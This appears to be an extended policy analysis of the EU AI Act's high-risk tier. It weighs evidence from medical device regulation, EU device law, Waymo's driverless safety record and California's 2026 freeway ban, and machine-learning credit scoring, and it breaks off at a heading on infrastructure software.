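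Stern found that approval times had little to do with technical novelty. *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, Smith School of Business' summary of her research, describes the main problem as uncertainty about evidence. Companies didn't know what data to collect, and the FDA didn't know how to judge what it received. After the FDA published formal guidance for nine types of device, approval times for later applicants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months.

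The pioneer in effect pays to work out the rules, and its competitors benefit. Smaller companies seem to avoid going first. The share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers.

The FDA shortened the waits without moving any devices to a lighter class, so unclear instructions cause part of the delay that seems to come from a heavy tier. Similarly, Chandra, Kao and colleagues found that the FDA's Breakthrough Therapy programme for promising drugs shortened clinical development by 23% without affecting safety, and helped inexperienced firms most.

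This makes the delay in the AI Act's technical standards look more harmful. Until the standards exist, nearly every provider of high-risk AI is a pioneer, even if similar products are already on the market.

### What testing is worth to buyers

Rogers and Stern mostly measure what regulation holds back. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, also measure the information it produces. They studied coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold heart arteries open, at hospitals in the United States and five European countries from 2004 to 2013. Both regions required proof of safety, but the FDA also wanted larger trials to establish how well each stent worked.

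European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, compared with 11 in the United States, and they got the stents that eventually reached both markets ten months earlier. But they knew less about the stents they could choose from. About 85% of the stents sold in the United States had a published trial, compared with 20% in Europe, and the typical trial record covered 1,313 patients in the United States, compared with 280 in Europe.

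Some stents were already on sale in Europe while their makers ran the larger trials for the FDA. Over about two years, European doctors' use of these stents increased and became steadier. Their use of stents without such trials did neither. Doctors evidently learned from the trials and hardly at all from ordinary use, probably because nobody systematically recorded which stents led to which outcomes.

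Grennan and Town used these patterns to build a model of how much testing is best. Each additional month of trials delays a stent by a month and costs its maker about $1.6 million, but it also reduces doctors' uncertainty about quality. With their estimates, the uncertainty left after *T* months of US-style trials is roughly

1 / √(29.2 + 1.6*T*)

where 29.2 stands for what doctors know from European testing and from experience with stents in general. Uncertainty starts at 0.19, falls to 0.14 after a year and reaches only 0.12 after two. The second year costs as much as the first but teaches doctors less than half as much, so at some point more testing isn't worth the wait.

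In the model, that point is 16 to 17 months beyond what Europe required. Total surplus (the combined benefit to patients and manufacturers after costs) would then be 3% higher than under European rules if the cost of trials kept some firms out of the market, or 6% higher if all of them still entered. US policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best policy in the model.

Europe's looser testing requirements look less careless once we account for what Europe learned from American trials. With that information, the optimal length of additional testing falls to between 6 and 13 months, and the gain from it falls to between 1% and 3%. If the FDA had relaxed its requirements to the European level, Europeans would have lost about 6% of their surplus from stents.

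Testing also made the market larger. In the model, if doctors had no test results, only 12.5% of patients examined for blocked arteries would get a stent. European testing raises this to 24%, and another two years of trials to nearly 30%. A manufacturer might therefore gain from a rule it opposes. But it often wouldn't run the trials voluntarily, because they tend to cost more than they add to its own profit.

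The best amount of testing depends heavily on how much there is to learn, as tests in Grennan and Town (2018), an earlier version, make clear:

| Assumption | Best additional testing | Gain in total surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 16–17 months | 3.4–6.3% |
| New stents vary twice as much in quality | 18–19 months | 9.6–13.1% |
| New stents vary half as much in quality | 0–1 months | 0–0.1% |
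| Trials are a fifth as informative | 0–1 months | 0–0.1% |

This largely reconciles the study with Rogers's. Additional testing is almost worthless when products vary little in quality, as one might expect of a mature device type, so a lighter tier makes sense for them. The heavier tier can be worth the delay when quality varies a lot and trials are good at revealing it.

Neither study covers the whole question, though. Grennan and Town take the inventions as given, so they leave out any stents that nobody developed because approval looked too expensive, which is the loss Rogers tries to measure. They also compare two amounts of testing on top of basic safety checks, so they can't say what would happen without those checks.

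### What carries over to AI

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that a heavy tier discourages small and inexperienced firms more than large ones. The effect will probably be smaller for AI, because the AI Act's duties cost far less than a clinical trial. Medical AI may be an exception, since it also has to meet the EU's medical device rules.

Europe doesn't yet have an equivalent of Rogers's experiment. The AI Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I, which resembles a down-classification. But the high-risk duties had never applied to machinery, so there is no earlier period under heavier rules to compare against.

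The argument from maturity is harder to apply to AI, because a product can keep its old purpose while the technology inside it changes completely. In the 1980s, researchers were testing programs that flag suspicious spots on mammograms. By Rogers's measure, such software has passed the 30-year mark, but today's neural networks fail in different ways from those early programs. Most other high-risk uses of AI are younger by any measure. Regulators would do better to consider how well people understand the current technology's failures than how long a product category has existed.

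AI systems also change after sale. A stent implanted in 2026 is the same object in 2030, but by then an AI scan reader may have had several updates and may be reading images from scanners not represented in its training data. Each update makes a pre-sale trial less informative, in Grennan and Town's terms. That weakens the case for a long trial before sale and strengthens the case for checking the product while people use it.

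Better checking after sale could be worth a lot. Grennan and Town estimate that if doctors had learned as much from ordinary use as from trials, at no additional cost, surplus from stents would have been 15% to 18% higher and trials beyond the European requirement would have been unnecessary. Software is easier to check after sale because it can record every output automatically. A hospital could compare what scan-reading software marked with the patient's diagnosis a year later. Hiring software is harder to check because its logs show which applicants it ranked low but not how well they would have done the job.

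Liability can also work alongside approval. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2021) analyses how to combine liability with tests before a product's introduction and withdrawal afterwards. But liability disciplines a company only if victims know they have been harmed and can trace the harm to the product. A patient whose spinal implant breaks can do both. A rejected job applicant usually doesn't know that software made a mistake, or even that the employer used any. Rogers adds that his results may depend on American courts, where companies face class actions and punitive damages, and that safety could decline in a country that strictly capped damages.

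Rogers's two main findings also conflict, because lighter rules mainly attract small firms, which lawsuits deter least. In the appliedAI Institute's sample of German AI start-ups, the median company in every tier had raised less than €2.5 million, so a single serious injury claim could exceed everything it owned. Rogers proposes requiring small firms to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a financial reason to check products before anyone gets hurt.

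## European device law and the double regulation of medical AI

Rogers studied devices that moved into lighter tiers. The EU did roughly the opposite with medical software. Its 2017 Medical Device Regulation (MDR) moved many programs from a class in which makers certified their own products to classes that require certification by a notified body. From August 2028, the AI Act is due to add its own duties for much of the same software. Most of the evidence so far concerns the MDR, which lawmakers didn't write with AI in mind.

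### The scandals behind the new rules

Three EU directives had governed medical devices since the 1990s. Under them, European patients often got complex new devices years before Americans did, but some of those devices arrived with too little evidence and later came off the market.

Political support for the old system collapsed around 2011, after investigators found that the French company Poly Implant Prothèse had for years been filling breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone its notified body had approved. The implants harmed thousands of women around the world. Some metal-on-metal hip replacements and surgical meshes also proved unsafe. In its *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025), the European Commission traces these failures to insufficient clinical data, lax supervision of notified bodies and poor reporting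 of problems after sale.

The scandals called for different remedies. An unannounced inspection might have exposed Poly Implant Prothèse, which deceived its notified body, but more clinical trials would hardly have helped. The problem with the hips and meshes was missing clinical evidence. The MDR tightened both inspections and the requirements for clinical evidence. It also requires makers to monitor their products after sale, and it gives every device a unique code so that hospitals can trace it.

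The law has applied since May 2021, a year later than planned because of the pandemic. Lawmakers have extended the transition several times since then. High-risk devices that met the old rules can now stay on sale until December 2027, and medium-risk ones until December 2028, if their makers meet certain conditions.

### How software moved up

Under the old directives, most stand-alone medical software was in Class I, where makers declare compliance themselves. Rule 11 of the MDR classifies software by how severely a wrong output could harm a patient.

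| What the software does | Class | Notified body? |
|---|---|---|
| Informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa | Yes |
| Informs decisions that could seriously harm a patient's health or lead to surgery | IIb | Yes |
| Informs decisions that could cause death or irreversible harm | III | Yes |
| Monitors vital signs whose changes could put a patient in immediate danger | IIb | Yes |
| Serves most other medical purposes, such as helping couples to conceive | I | No |

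The AI Act treats a medical device as high-risk if it needs a notified body, so Rule 11 largely determines which medical AI faces the heavier duties of both laws.

The change is still incomplete. A company that certified its own program before May 2021 can keep selling it until the end of 2028 if it applied to a notified body in time and hasn't significantly changed the program. So a hospital in 2026 may be using a scan-reading program that an outside assessor has examined alongside another that no assessor has approved.

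In principle, a researcher could compare the programs that moved up with those that stayed in Class I, as Rogers did for devices that moved down, but the data are poor. EUDAMED, the EU's device database, was still too incomplete in 2025 for the Commission to count the devices on the market, so it can't show whether the number of certified AI products for radiology rose or fell when the rules changed. The pandemic also disrupted audits and clinical studies in the years that matter most for the comparison.

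### Too few assessors, then enough of them

In the first years of the MDR there weren't enough notified bodies. Each one had to qualify again under the new law, which has taken 1,041 days on average, or nearly three years. Meanwhile manufacturers needed MDR certificates for products already on sale as well as for new ones.

By October 2025 the EU had 51 notified bodies for medical devices, and 12 more applications were pending. The European Commission considers this capacity comparable to that under the directives and reports that companies no longer see capacity as a main problem. The most recent body to qualify took 745 days to do so.

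Even with 51 notified bodies, there can be shortages for some types of device, because each body may certify only the types for which it has proven expertise. Few cover the most complex types. Of 1,149 refused applications in the evaluation, 55% failed because the device was outside the notified body's remit. To widen its remit, a body must go through the whole designation procedure again, and only three of nine such requests had succeeded by 2025.

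Getting certificates for both a quality management system and a product usually takes 13 to 24 months, with notified bodies and manufacturers each accounting for about half of that time. Among the notified bodies surveyed, 71% said that more than half of the clinical or performance evaluation reports they receive are incomplete or inaccurate. Notified bodies have an interest in blaming manufacturers, however, and some of these deficiencies may stem from the uncertainty about evidence that Stern found in the United States.

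Notified bodies reported 28,069 applications and 10,554 certificates under the MDR by October 2024. The number of certificates was 42% of the 25,034 issued under the old directives, according to a Commission footnote, although the Commission describes the two totals as comparable. The number of applications was closer to the old total, so manufacturers had evidently asked for certificates on the old scale, but most of the certificates had not yet been issued.

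### What a certificate costs

In the evaluation, manufacturers reported the whole cost of obtaining a certificate, including staff, documents and clinical data, while notified bodies reported only their fees. The table shows averages for the most recent certificates of the main types.

| Certificate | Whole cost, as manufacturers report it | Notified body's fee | Yearly upkeep, as manufacturers report it |
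|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | €883,000 (56 responses) | €49,000 | €73,000 |
| Product | €386,000 (33 responses) | €68,000 | €49,000 |

Fees make up only about 6% of the cost for the quality management system and 18% for the product, so lowering them alone would save manufacturers little. Manufacturers spend most of the money producing the evidence and paperwork that the notified body reviews. A clinical evaluation, which gathers and assesses the clinical data on a device, costs between about €30,000 and €250,000, depending on the device's class.

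None of these totals measures added cost, because nobody subtracted what manufacturers would have spent anyway. The samples are also so small that one company can distort an average. In the parallel figures for laboratory tests, five manufacturers reported an average of €1.2 million for a first quality certificate. The average falls to €132,000 without one certificate that cost €5.5 million and covered many devices.

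Even with generous allowances for these faults, device law probably costs a maker of medical AI far more than the AI Act will. On Renda and colleagues' figures, complying with the AI Act would cost a firm €42,000 to €67,000 for its second product, only 11% to 17% of the average cost of a product certificate under the MDR. These percentages overstate the AI Act's added cost wherever the two laws require the same work.

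### Products that disappeared

Trade associations have warned since the MDR took effect that it would drive useful products off the market. The best-known figures come from MedTech Europe, the European association of device makers. In its 2022 survey, over half of manufacturers planned to cut their product ranges. In 2024, only 52% intended to move their orphan devices, which treat rare conditions, to the new rules, and 29% intended to move none of them. These are the stated plans of companies that were asking for lighter rules at the time.

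The European Commission concludes that nobody can yet credibly estimate how far the MDR alone has reduced supply. It has no reliable count of devices from before the change, and the pandemic and broken supply chains also caused shortages. What authorities have recorded is less dramatic than the surveys but not reassuring:

- Since January 2025, manufacturers have had to warn authorities before they stop supplying a product if patients could suffer. Authorities had received 40 warnings by the time of the evaluation, and about a third concerned products with no alternative.
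- National authorities have granted 750 exemptions that let a device onto the market without the normal assessment because patients needed it. Some of these cover the same device in several countries, and the count includes pandemic years.

Hospitals report more device shortages than the warnings suggest. Almost 60% of the health professionals surveyed had faced shortages in the previous three years, and 61% of hospital pharmacists reported shortages where they worked. Clinicians' answers deserve more weight than manufacturers' because clinicians have less to gain from lighter rules. But a doctor who can't get a catheter seldom knows whether the law, the pandemic or a factory fire caused the shortage.

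Manufacturers say they drop products because of low sales, low profits and revenue that doesn't justify approval, which is consistent with approval having a large fixed cost. At a 20% profit margin, the hypothetical heart software for 40 hospitals, with €1 million in yearly revenue, would need almost two years' profit to pay for an average product certificate, while a tumour detector with €100 million in yearly revenue would need about a week's. Like the AI Act, the MDR therefore most burdens products with small markets, including those for children with rare diseases.

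Broad measures of innovation have not collapsed, but they are weak evidence of the MDR's effect, because companies invent for a world market and health spending was growing anyway. The market grew by about 6% a year over the past decade, and patents granted in the sector rose by 29.5% between 2017 and 2024. In the evaluation's consultations, most respondents said the law had not helped innovation, and many described a shift towards launching first in the United States.

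### Whether patients are safer

The evidence of benefits is at least as weak. Reports of serious incidents rose by over 20% between 2022 and 2024, and authorities now check more than eight times as many product samples as before. Both figures describe more monitoring. Like the American reports that Fiedler questioned, they can't show whether devices became safer.

The Commission also notes that no scandal as large as the one over breast implants has occurred under the MDR. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the law works, because such scandals are rare and most devices on the market still date from the old rules. Nobody has estimated how many injuries the law has prevented. It is hard to judge the law today because its benefits may take a decade to become visible, while manufacturers can already list its costs.

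### What the AI Act adds

Device makers complain that the AI Act makes them do the same work twice. Much of the list does look familiar.

| AI Act duty | Does the MDR already require it? |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Yes for health and safety; risks to fundamental rights are new |
| Quality management system | Yes, with additions for handling data |
| Technical documentation | Yes, with more detail on how the AI works |
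| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Mostly |
| Instructions for users | Yes, with more on the system's limits |
| Monitoring after sale | Yes |
| Quality of training data and checks for bias | No specific duty |
| Human oversight | No specific duty |
| Automatic logs | No specific duty |

Flora Giorgio, a Commission official, has said that the MDR does not currently cover human oversight, data integrity or bias. By her account, rules on these matters would be missing if lawmakers removed the AI Act's duties without replacing them.

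The MDR doesn't tell device makers to check their training data for bias, though a company might argue that it covers bias indirectly, because a device has to work for the patients it is meant for. If a program that detects skin cancer was trained almost entirely on pictures of light skin, a good assessor would ask how it performs on dark skin and could refuse a certificate. But this depends on the assessor thinking to ask, whereas the AI Act requires the maker to examine the training data for such gaps.

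The money at stake in the overlap is modest. Renda and colleagues estimated that the Act's five main requirements cost €29,277 per system. Of that, €18,750 is for documentation, information for users, and robustness and accuracy, which the MDR largely covers. The other €10,527, or 36%, is for training data and human oversight. If a maker had to pay for the overlapping part twice, removing the duplication would save about 5% of the cost of an average product certificate.

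The original Act already contains provisions meant to prevent duplicate compliance work. A manufacturer can keep one technical file for both laws, and its notified body can check both sets of requirements in one assessment. For medical devices, incident reports under the Act cover only breaches of fundamental rights, since the MDR covers injuries.

This is harder in practice because an authority has to confirm that a notified body has the right expertise before the body can check a device against the AI Act. The European Commission found that problems with this step leave manufacturers unsure when they will get their certificates. A body that applied in early December 2026 and waited 745 days, as long as the fastest recent applicant for full designation under the MDR, would miss the start of the Act's duties for medical devices by more than four months. The AI check is narrower and should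 take less time, but there isn't much time to spare.

The timing makes this worse because the same assessors will face three sources of work within about a year. The deadline for older high-risk devices is December 2027, the AI Act's duties for devices begin in August 2028, and the deadline for older medium-risk devices is December 2028.

### The dispute over Section B

Lawmakers have debated since late 2025 whether medical devices should stay in Section A of the Act's Annex I or move to Section B, where the high-risk duties would apply to them only through device law.

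The Commission's initial proposals conflicted. Its AI Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would postpone the duties but keep medical devices in Section A. On 16 December it proposed a revision of the MDR that would move them to Section B. *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, describes this revision as a simplification proposed after the evaluation found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks.

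The revision would also change how the law classifies medical software, according to *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification* (Al-Faruque, 2026). This change could matter as much as the move to Section B. A program that drops to Class I no longer needs a notified body, so it also leaves the AI Act's high-risk tier unless Annex III lists its use.

In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Omnibus and backed a single assessment route for medical devices. According to MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, Parliament kept the substance of the high-risk requirements, including human oversight and data governance, but wanted device assessors to check them as part of the MDR procedure.

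In the negotiations over the AI Omnibus, the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, insisted on keeping the requirements of both laws, according to MedTech Europe. The May 2026 deal followed the Council's position on medical devices, which stayed in Section A, while machinery moved to Section B. As a compromise, the deal gave the Commission the power to switch off AI Act duties that duplicate product law. Taylor Wessing expected the revision of the MDR to become the "principal forum" for settling the overlap.

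Treating machinery differently from medical devices is hard to justify by risk alone, since industrial robots and wrong diagnoses can both kill people. For either type of product, the priority is to have good rules for AI in the product's own law by the time the Act's direct duties stop applying.

By June the governments seemed less united. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report on the MDR revision, records that several countries supported a single framework for AI devices. Some of them wanted to strengthen the proposal's powers to write AI requirements into device law.

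The European Parliament's public health committee voted on the revision on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The move to Section B seems to have survived, since TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, warned the same day about exemptions from the AI Act. In June the Council of the EU reported that the full Parliament aimed to vote in early 2027. Parliament and the governments must then agree on a common text. If they do so quickly, medical devices could leave Section A before the Act's high-risk duties apply to them.

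### Who wants what

MedTech Europe and the German trade association BVMed object mainly to duplication. They argue that device makers already work under a strict law with specialised assessors, and that a second law adds paperwork and uncertainty without making patients safer. MedTech Europe says the move to Section B would change who checks the safeguards and how, but not the safeguards themselves. Its members would save money, but the argument doesn't depend on their motives. If the same assessor can check a program once against one set of rules, adding a second set needs a justification.

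TÜV-Verband fears that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks will create new risks for patients. The TIC Council, an international association of testing and certification companies, also cites patient safety. Members of both groups earn fees from assessments, and the European Commission found that these fees have risen significantly under the MDR. Their warnings about fewer assessments therefore need the most caution. They have a weaker financial interest in the AI question, because notified bodies would still assess devices under the MDR after a move to Section B.

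Health Action International, a non-profit that campaigns on access to medicines and health technology, also raises safety concerns, and it does not earn fees from assessments.

The two camps are partly describing different versions of the reform. The industry is right that patients lose little if device law takes over the duties on bias, data and human oversight before the AI Act's direct duties end. But if those duties end first and the new device rules come years later, or never, TÜV-Verband is right that the move amounts to an exemption. Giorgio's statement suggests that the missing rules are substantial. EUDAMED, the MDR's database, is years behind schedule, which is a reason to doubt that the new rules would arrive on time.

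### How much of the burden comes from the tier

Products in a heavily regulated tier need an outside check, but the tier doesn't determine how long a company waits for one or how many laws the assessor has to apply. Those two things cause much of the trouble in medicine.

Suppose a scan reader would earn €10 million a year with a 20% profit margin. If certification takes 24 months instead of 18, both within the usual range, the maker loses or delays €1 million in profit. That is about 15 times the highest estimate of what the AI Act would cost for the product. Shortening the wait by twelve days would offset the Act's entire direct cost.

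More assessors, clearer instructions on evidence and a single procedure could shorten the wait without moving any product to a lighter tier. The growth in notified bodies since the early years of the MDR already seems to have relieved the worst shortage. But manufacturers cause about half of the delay themselves, and a clinical study takes time however many assessors are free.

Critics can fairly answer that the change of tier helped create the queue, because Rule 11 sent a large group of software makers to notified bodies just as those bodies had to requalify. Lighter rules can also backfire. The proposed revision would cut the fees small manufacturers pay, and the Council of the EU reports that several governments fear for the finances of notified bodies, some of which are small firms too. If a few closed, the companies the discount was meant to help would again face a queue.

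## Vehicles, credit and infrastructure

Makers of medical AI face two demanding laws for one product. The AI Act works differently for the critics' other main examples, which are vehicles, credit and infrastructure. It has almost no direct effect on the software that drives a car, but it covers most automated decisions about consumer loans. In power and water networks, a program's tier depends largely on what would happen if it failed.

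### What governs a driverless car in Europe

A manufacturer needs type approval to sell a car model in the EU. A national authority tests the model and certifies it for the whole EU. Because the type-approval laws are in Section B of Annex I, the Act affects driving software only through those laws. When the European Commission writes new rules on AI under vehicle law, it must take into account the Act's technical requirements, such as those on training data, logs and human oversight. It doesn't have to include the quality management system, which is the largest one-off cost for a firm new to regulation.

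Vehicle law is itself strict. Under technical rules the Commission adopted in 2022, the manufacturer of a fully automated vehicle must define the conditions in which the vehicle can drive itself and show how the vehicle handles the hazards it may meet in those conditions. The approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety procedures, checks its evidence and tests the vehicle on a track and on public roads. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its fleet and report dangerous events.

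The rules give an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. No manufacturer can prove by test driving that its cars meet this limit. To be 95% confident, it would need about 30 million hours without a death, or 900 million kilometres at an average of 30 km/h. That is twice the distance the American company Waymo had driven without a human at the wheel by June 2026. Approval therefore has to rest on simulation, inspection and engineering arguments, and statistical proof can come only once the cars are in service.

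Two other limits probably have more effect on how many driverless cars Europe gets. The 2022 rules allowed approval only for small series, which for passenger cars means at most 1,500 of each type a year. The Commission promised in 2025 to relax that limit. National law also determines where the cars may operate, and not every country has a law that allows them. Germany has allowed driverless cars since 2021, but only in approved areas and with a human supervisor who can intervene remotely.

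The Act does apply directly to some other transport software. A program that controls traffic lights can be high-risk as a safety component in road traffic, and software that rates individual drivers is high-risk under the employment heading. An AI system that a taxi company used to score its drivers would therefore be subject to all the Act's high-risk duties, but one that replaced the drivers would be regulated mainly by vehicle law.

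### What Waymo's cars have achieved

The best evidence of the value of driverless cars comes from the United States. Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, two years before the EU adopted its technical rules for such cars. On its safety page, Waymo compares its cars' record over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with that of human drivers.

| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided |
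|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
| Pedestrian injured | 93% | 87 |
| Cyclist injured | 86% | 56 |

In the first row, Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers have 3.77. Over the whole distance, that is about 182 crashes instead of 1,023.

These are the company's own calculations, and they depend a lot on the human benchmark. Roughly a third of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human rate to correct for this. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The resulting human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, which explains most of the difference between the 90% reduction in San Francisco and the 65% reduction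 in Los Angeles. Waymo's own rate differs much less, at 0.67 and 0.86.

Waymo's cars do best at intersections, where they had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles. They had only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes, which make up nearly half of their remaining injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so in many of these another driver probably hit its car from behind.

An independent check reached a similar result for injuries. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, used crash reports from 2021 to 2024. It excluded duplicates and trivial incidents, counting only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. Its rate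 of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The results varied widely by city. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to rely on Waymo for its mileage. Other driverless car companies don't publish theirs, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates. David Harkey, the institute's president, considers the federal reporting system too weak to monitor a large expansion.

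Even so, the potential value is large. Suppose 1,500 driverless cars each cover 50,000 miles a year in Europe, or 75 million miles in total. If they avoided as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo's cars do on average, they would prevent about 230 a year. With the smaller reduction Waymo reports for Phoenix, they would prevent about 100. The true figure could be lower still, because some passengers would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home, and human drivers in European cities may crash less often than those in American ones.

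### Why California closed its freeways to Waymo

Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, where the company's cars had problems in autumn 2026. On 5 November, three drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. According to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the department called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the fault. Waymo said the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. Its cars are still running on city streets.

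The department imposed the ban through the permits that California requires for driverless cars. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) notes that the restrictions cover the permits for both testing and commercial service, so Waymo can't run driverless tests of a fix on those roads either. The company then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, where the California order doesn't apply. The ban was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had stopped Waymo's freeway rides in California, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

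The first halt followed similar incidents in May. A filing with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, shows that Waymo's own safety committee restricted freeway driving and that its safety board decided on a recall on 8 June. A recall for a software fault usually means an update. Waymo began installing one on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June, but the November incidents suggest that the update didn't fully solve the problem.

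Two more recalls followed the ban. They cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that Waymo had already installed a fix for the second fault but was still working on one for the first.

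None of these restrictions came from an AI risk tier. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and NHTSA steps in when a defect appears. California also requires permits. This is close to the after-release approach Draghi wanted for AI in Europe.

The episode partly supports both sides. California acted six days after the first November incident and restricted only the roads where it saw a hazard. An approval process lasting a year or more could hardly have responded as quickly or as narrowly. But the fault had already occurred in May, and road workers were exposed to it again after Waymo thought it had found a fix. A test before release might have caught the fault, but only if it included the right kinds of construction sites.

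Europe's driverless cars would gain little from a lighter AI Act. The critics would have better evidence if they made the same argument about type approval, which limits the number of cars.

### Which credit decisions the Act covers

Consumer credit comes closest to the critics' description. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), from the European leasing industry's federation, confirms that the high-risk tier covers AI that evaluates a person's creditworthiness but not AI that detects financial fraud. The preamble to the Act also excludes models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses.

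The exemption for capital models is limited because, under EU banking law, a bank that calculates capital from its own ratings is also expected to use them in its lending decisions. A model that helps decide whether a person gets a loan is high-risk, even if the bank also uses it to calculate capital.

Lenders already have many duties under other laws:

- Bank supervisors must approve the models that banks use to set their own capital requirements, and they can demand changes.
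- The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) governs the security and reliability of financial firms' computer systems.
- Data protection law restricts fully automated decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit bureau's score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The case involved SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau.
- A new consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives applicants a right to an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses them automatically. It also forbids lenders to use data from social networks.

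The European Banking Authority, which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, compared the AI Act with banking and payments law in November 2025 and found no significant contradictions, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services*. But the law firm warns that satisfying a banking supervisor doesn't automatically make a lender compliant with the Act.

The Act reduces some of its overlap with financial law. A bank that meets financial law's governance requirements has largely met the Act's requirement for a quality management system, and it can keep its logs and technical files with its existing records. But the European Banking Authority noted that the Act has no similar relief for human oversight, data governance or cybersecurity, even where financial law already has extensive rules. The AI Omnibus won't change that. Its new power to switch off duplicate duties, as Orrick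 describes it, concerns the product laws in Annex I, which don't include banking law.

The relief also depends on what kind of company builds the model. A start-up that sells credit scores to banks but isn't itself a regulated financial institution has to build the full quality management system. The same scoring model could therefore cost a small software firm much more to bring to market than it would cost a bank.

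### What better credit scoring is worth

Better scoring can benefit both lenders and borrowers, since a lender that can tell reliable applicants from risky ones can approve more people without losing more money. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2019), in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*, reported results from Upstart, an online lender that uses machine learning and data on education and employment. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, and interest rates on the approved loans were 16% lower on average. Upstart ran the comparison itself and chose the traditional model, so these figures are probably near the favourable end of the plausible range.

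New data can improve credit scoring as much as a cleverer model can. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020) studied more than 250,000 purchases from a German online shop that lets customers pay after delivery. They measured how often a score ranks a randomly chosen customer who pays above one who doesn't, which guessing would get right 50% of the time. A credit bureau's score was right 68.3% of the time. A score based on a few simple facts about the customer's visit to the shop, such as device type and email provider, was right 69.6% of the time, and combining the two raised this to 73.6%.

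The researchers got this result with ordinary statistics. A lender copying it in Europe would have to consider data protection law at least as much as the AI Act, because most of the gain came from personal data that credit bureaus don't normally use.

More accurate scoring doesn't benefit everyone equally. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted defaults on American mortgages with traditional statistics and with machine learning. Machine learning was more accurate, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from it. In a simulated loan market that used the new predictions, interest rates varied more both between and within ethnic groups.

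The researchers found that most of the disparity came from the model's flexibility, which let it pick up complicated links between a borrower's circumstances and the risk of default. Only a small part came from the model working out borrowers' race from other data. A lender therefore can't remove the disparity just by deleting race, or close substitutes for it, from the data.

The bias checks in the AI Act would help reveal such a disparity, which supports the case for putting credit scoring in the high-risk tier. But the lender would still have to decide what to do about it. If the model predicts defaults accurately, narrowing the gap might mean accepting more losses or charging some reliable borrowers more.

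*How Costly Is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) finds that American credit scores predict default less precisely for disadvantaged groups, mainly because those borrowers have short or sparse credit histories. In the paper's model of the mortgage market, making the scores equally precise for everyone would close about half of the gap in approval rates. Better data could then make lending both more profitable and fairer, and the Act's data-quality requirements encourage the use of such data, at least if the lender can legally obtain it.

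Testing for ethnic bias is also difficult in practice, because a lender usually needs to know or estimate applicants' ethnicity, and data protection law tightly restricts the use of such information. The original Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems, including lenders in that tier, to use it to find and correct bias. As Orrick explains, the AI Omnibus extends that permission to AI more widely, but only where using the information is strictly necessary and synthetic or less sensitive data won't do.

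A lender's size mostly determines whether the Act's costs would stop it from adopting a better model. Suppose a lender makes €100 million of loans a year and loses 3% of that to defaults. If machine learning cut those losses by a tenth, the lender would save €300,000 a year, about the rough first-year cost of compliance for a small firm starting from nothing. A bank that makes €5 billion of loans a year would save €15 million and recover the same cost in about a week.

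A small lender could buy its scores from a credit bureau, which can spread the cost of compliance over hundreds of customers. The lender would still have a deployer's duties, including the fundamental rights impact assessment. Buying scores might be cheaper for society than having every small lender build and certify its own model, but it would also give the established bureaus more power over the market.

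All these studies measure the gain from better scoring, and most of them use American data. None shows how much of the gain the AI Act will prevent.

### Which infrastructure software is high-risk

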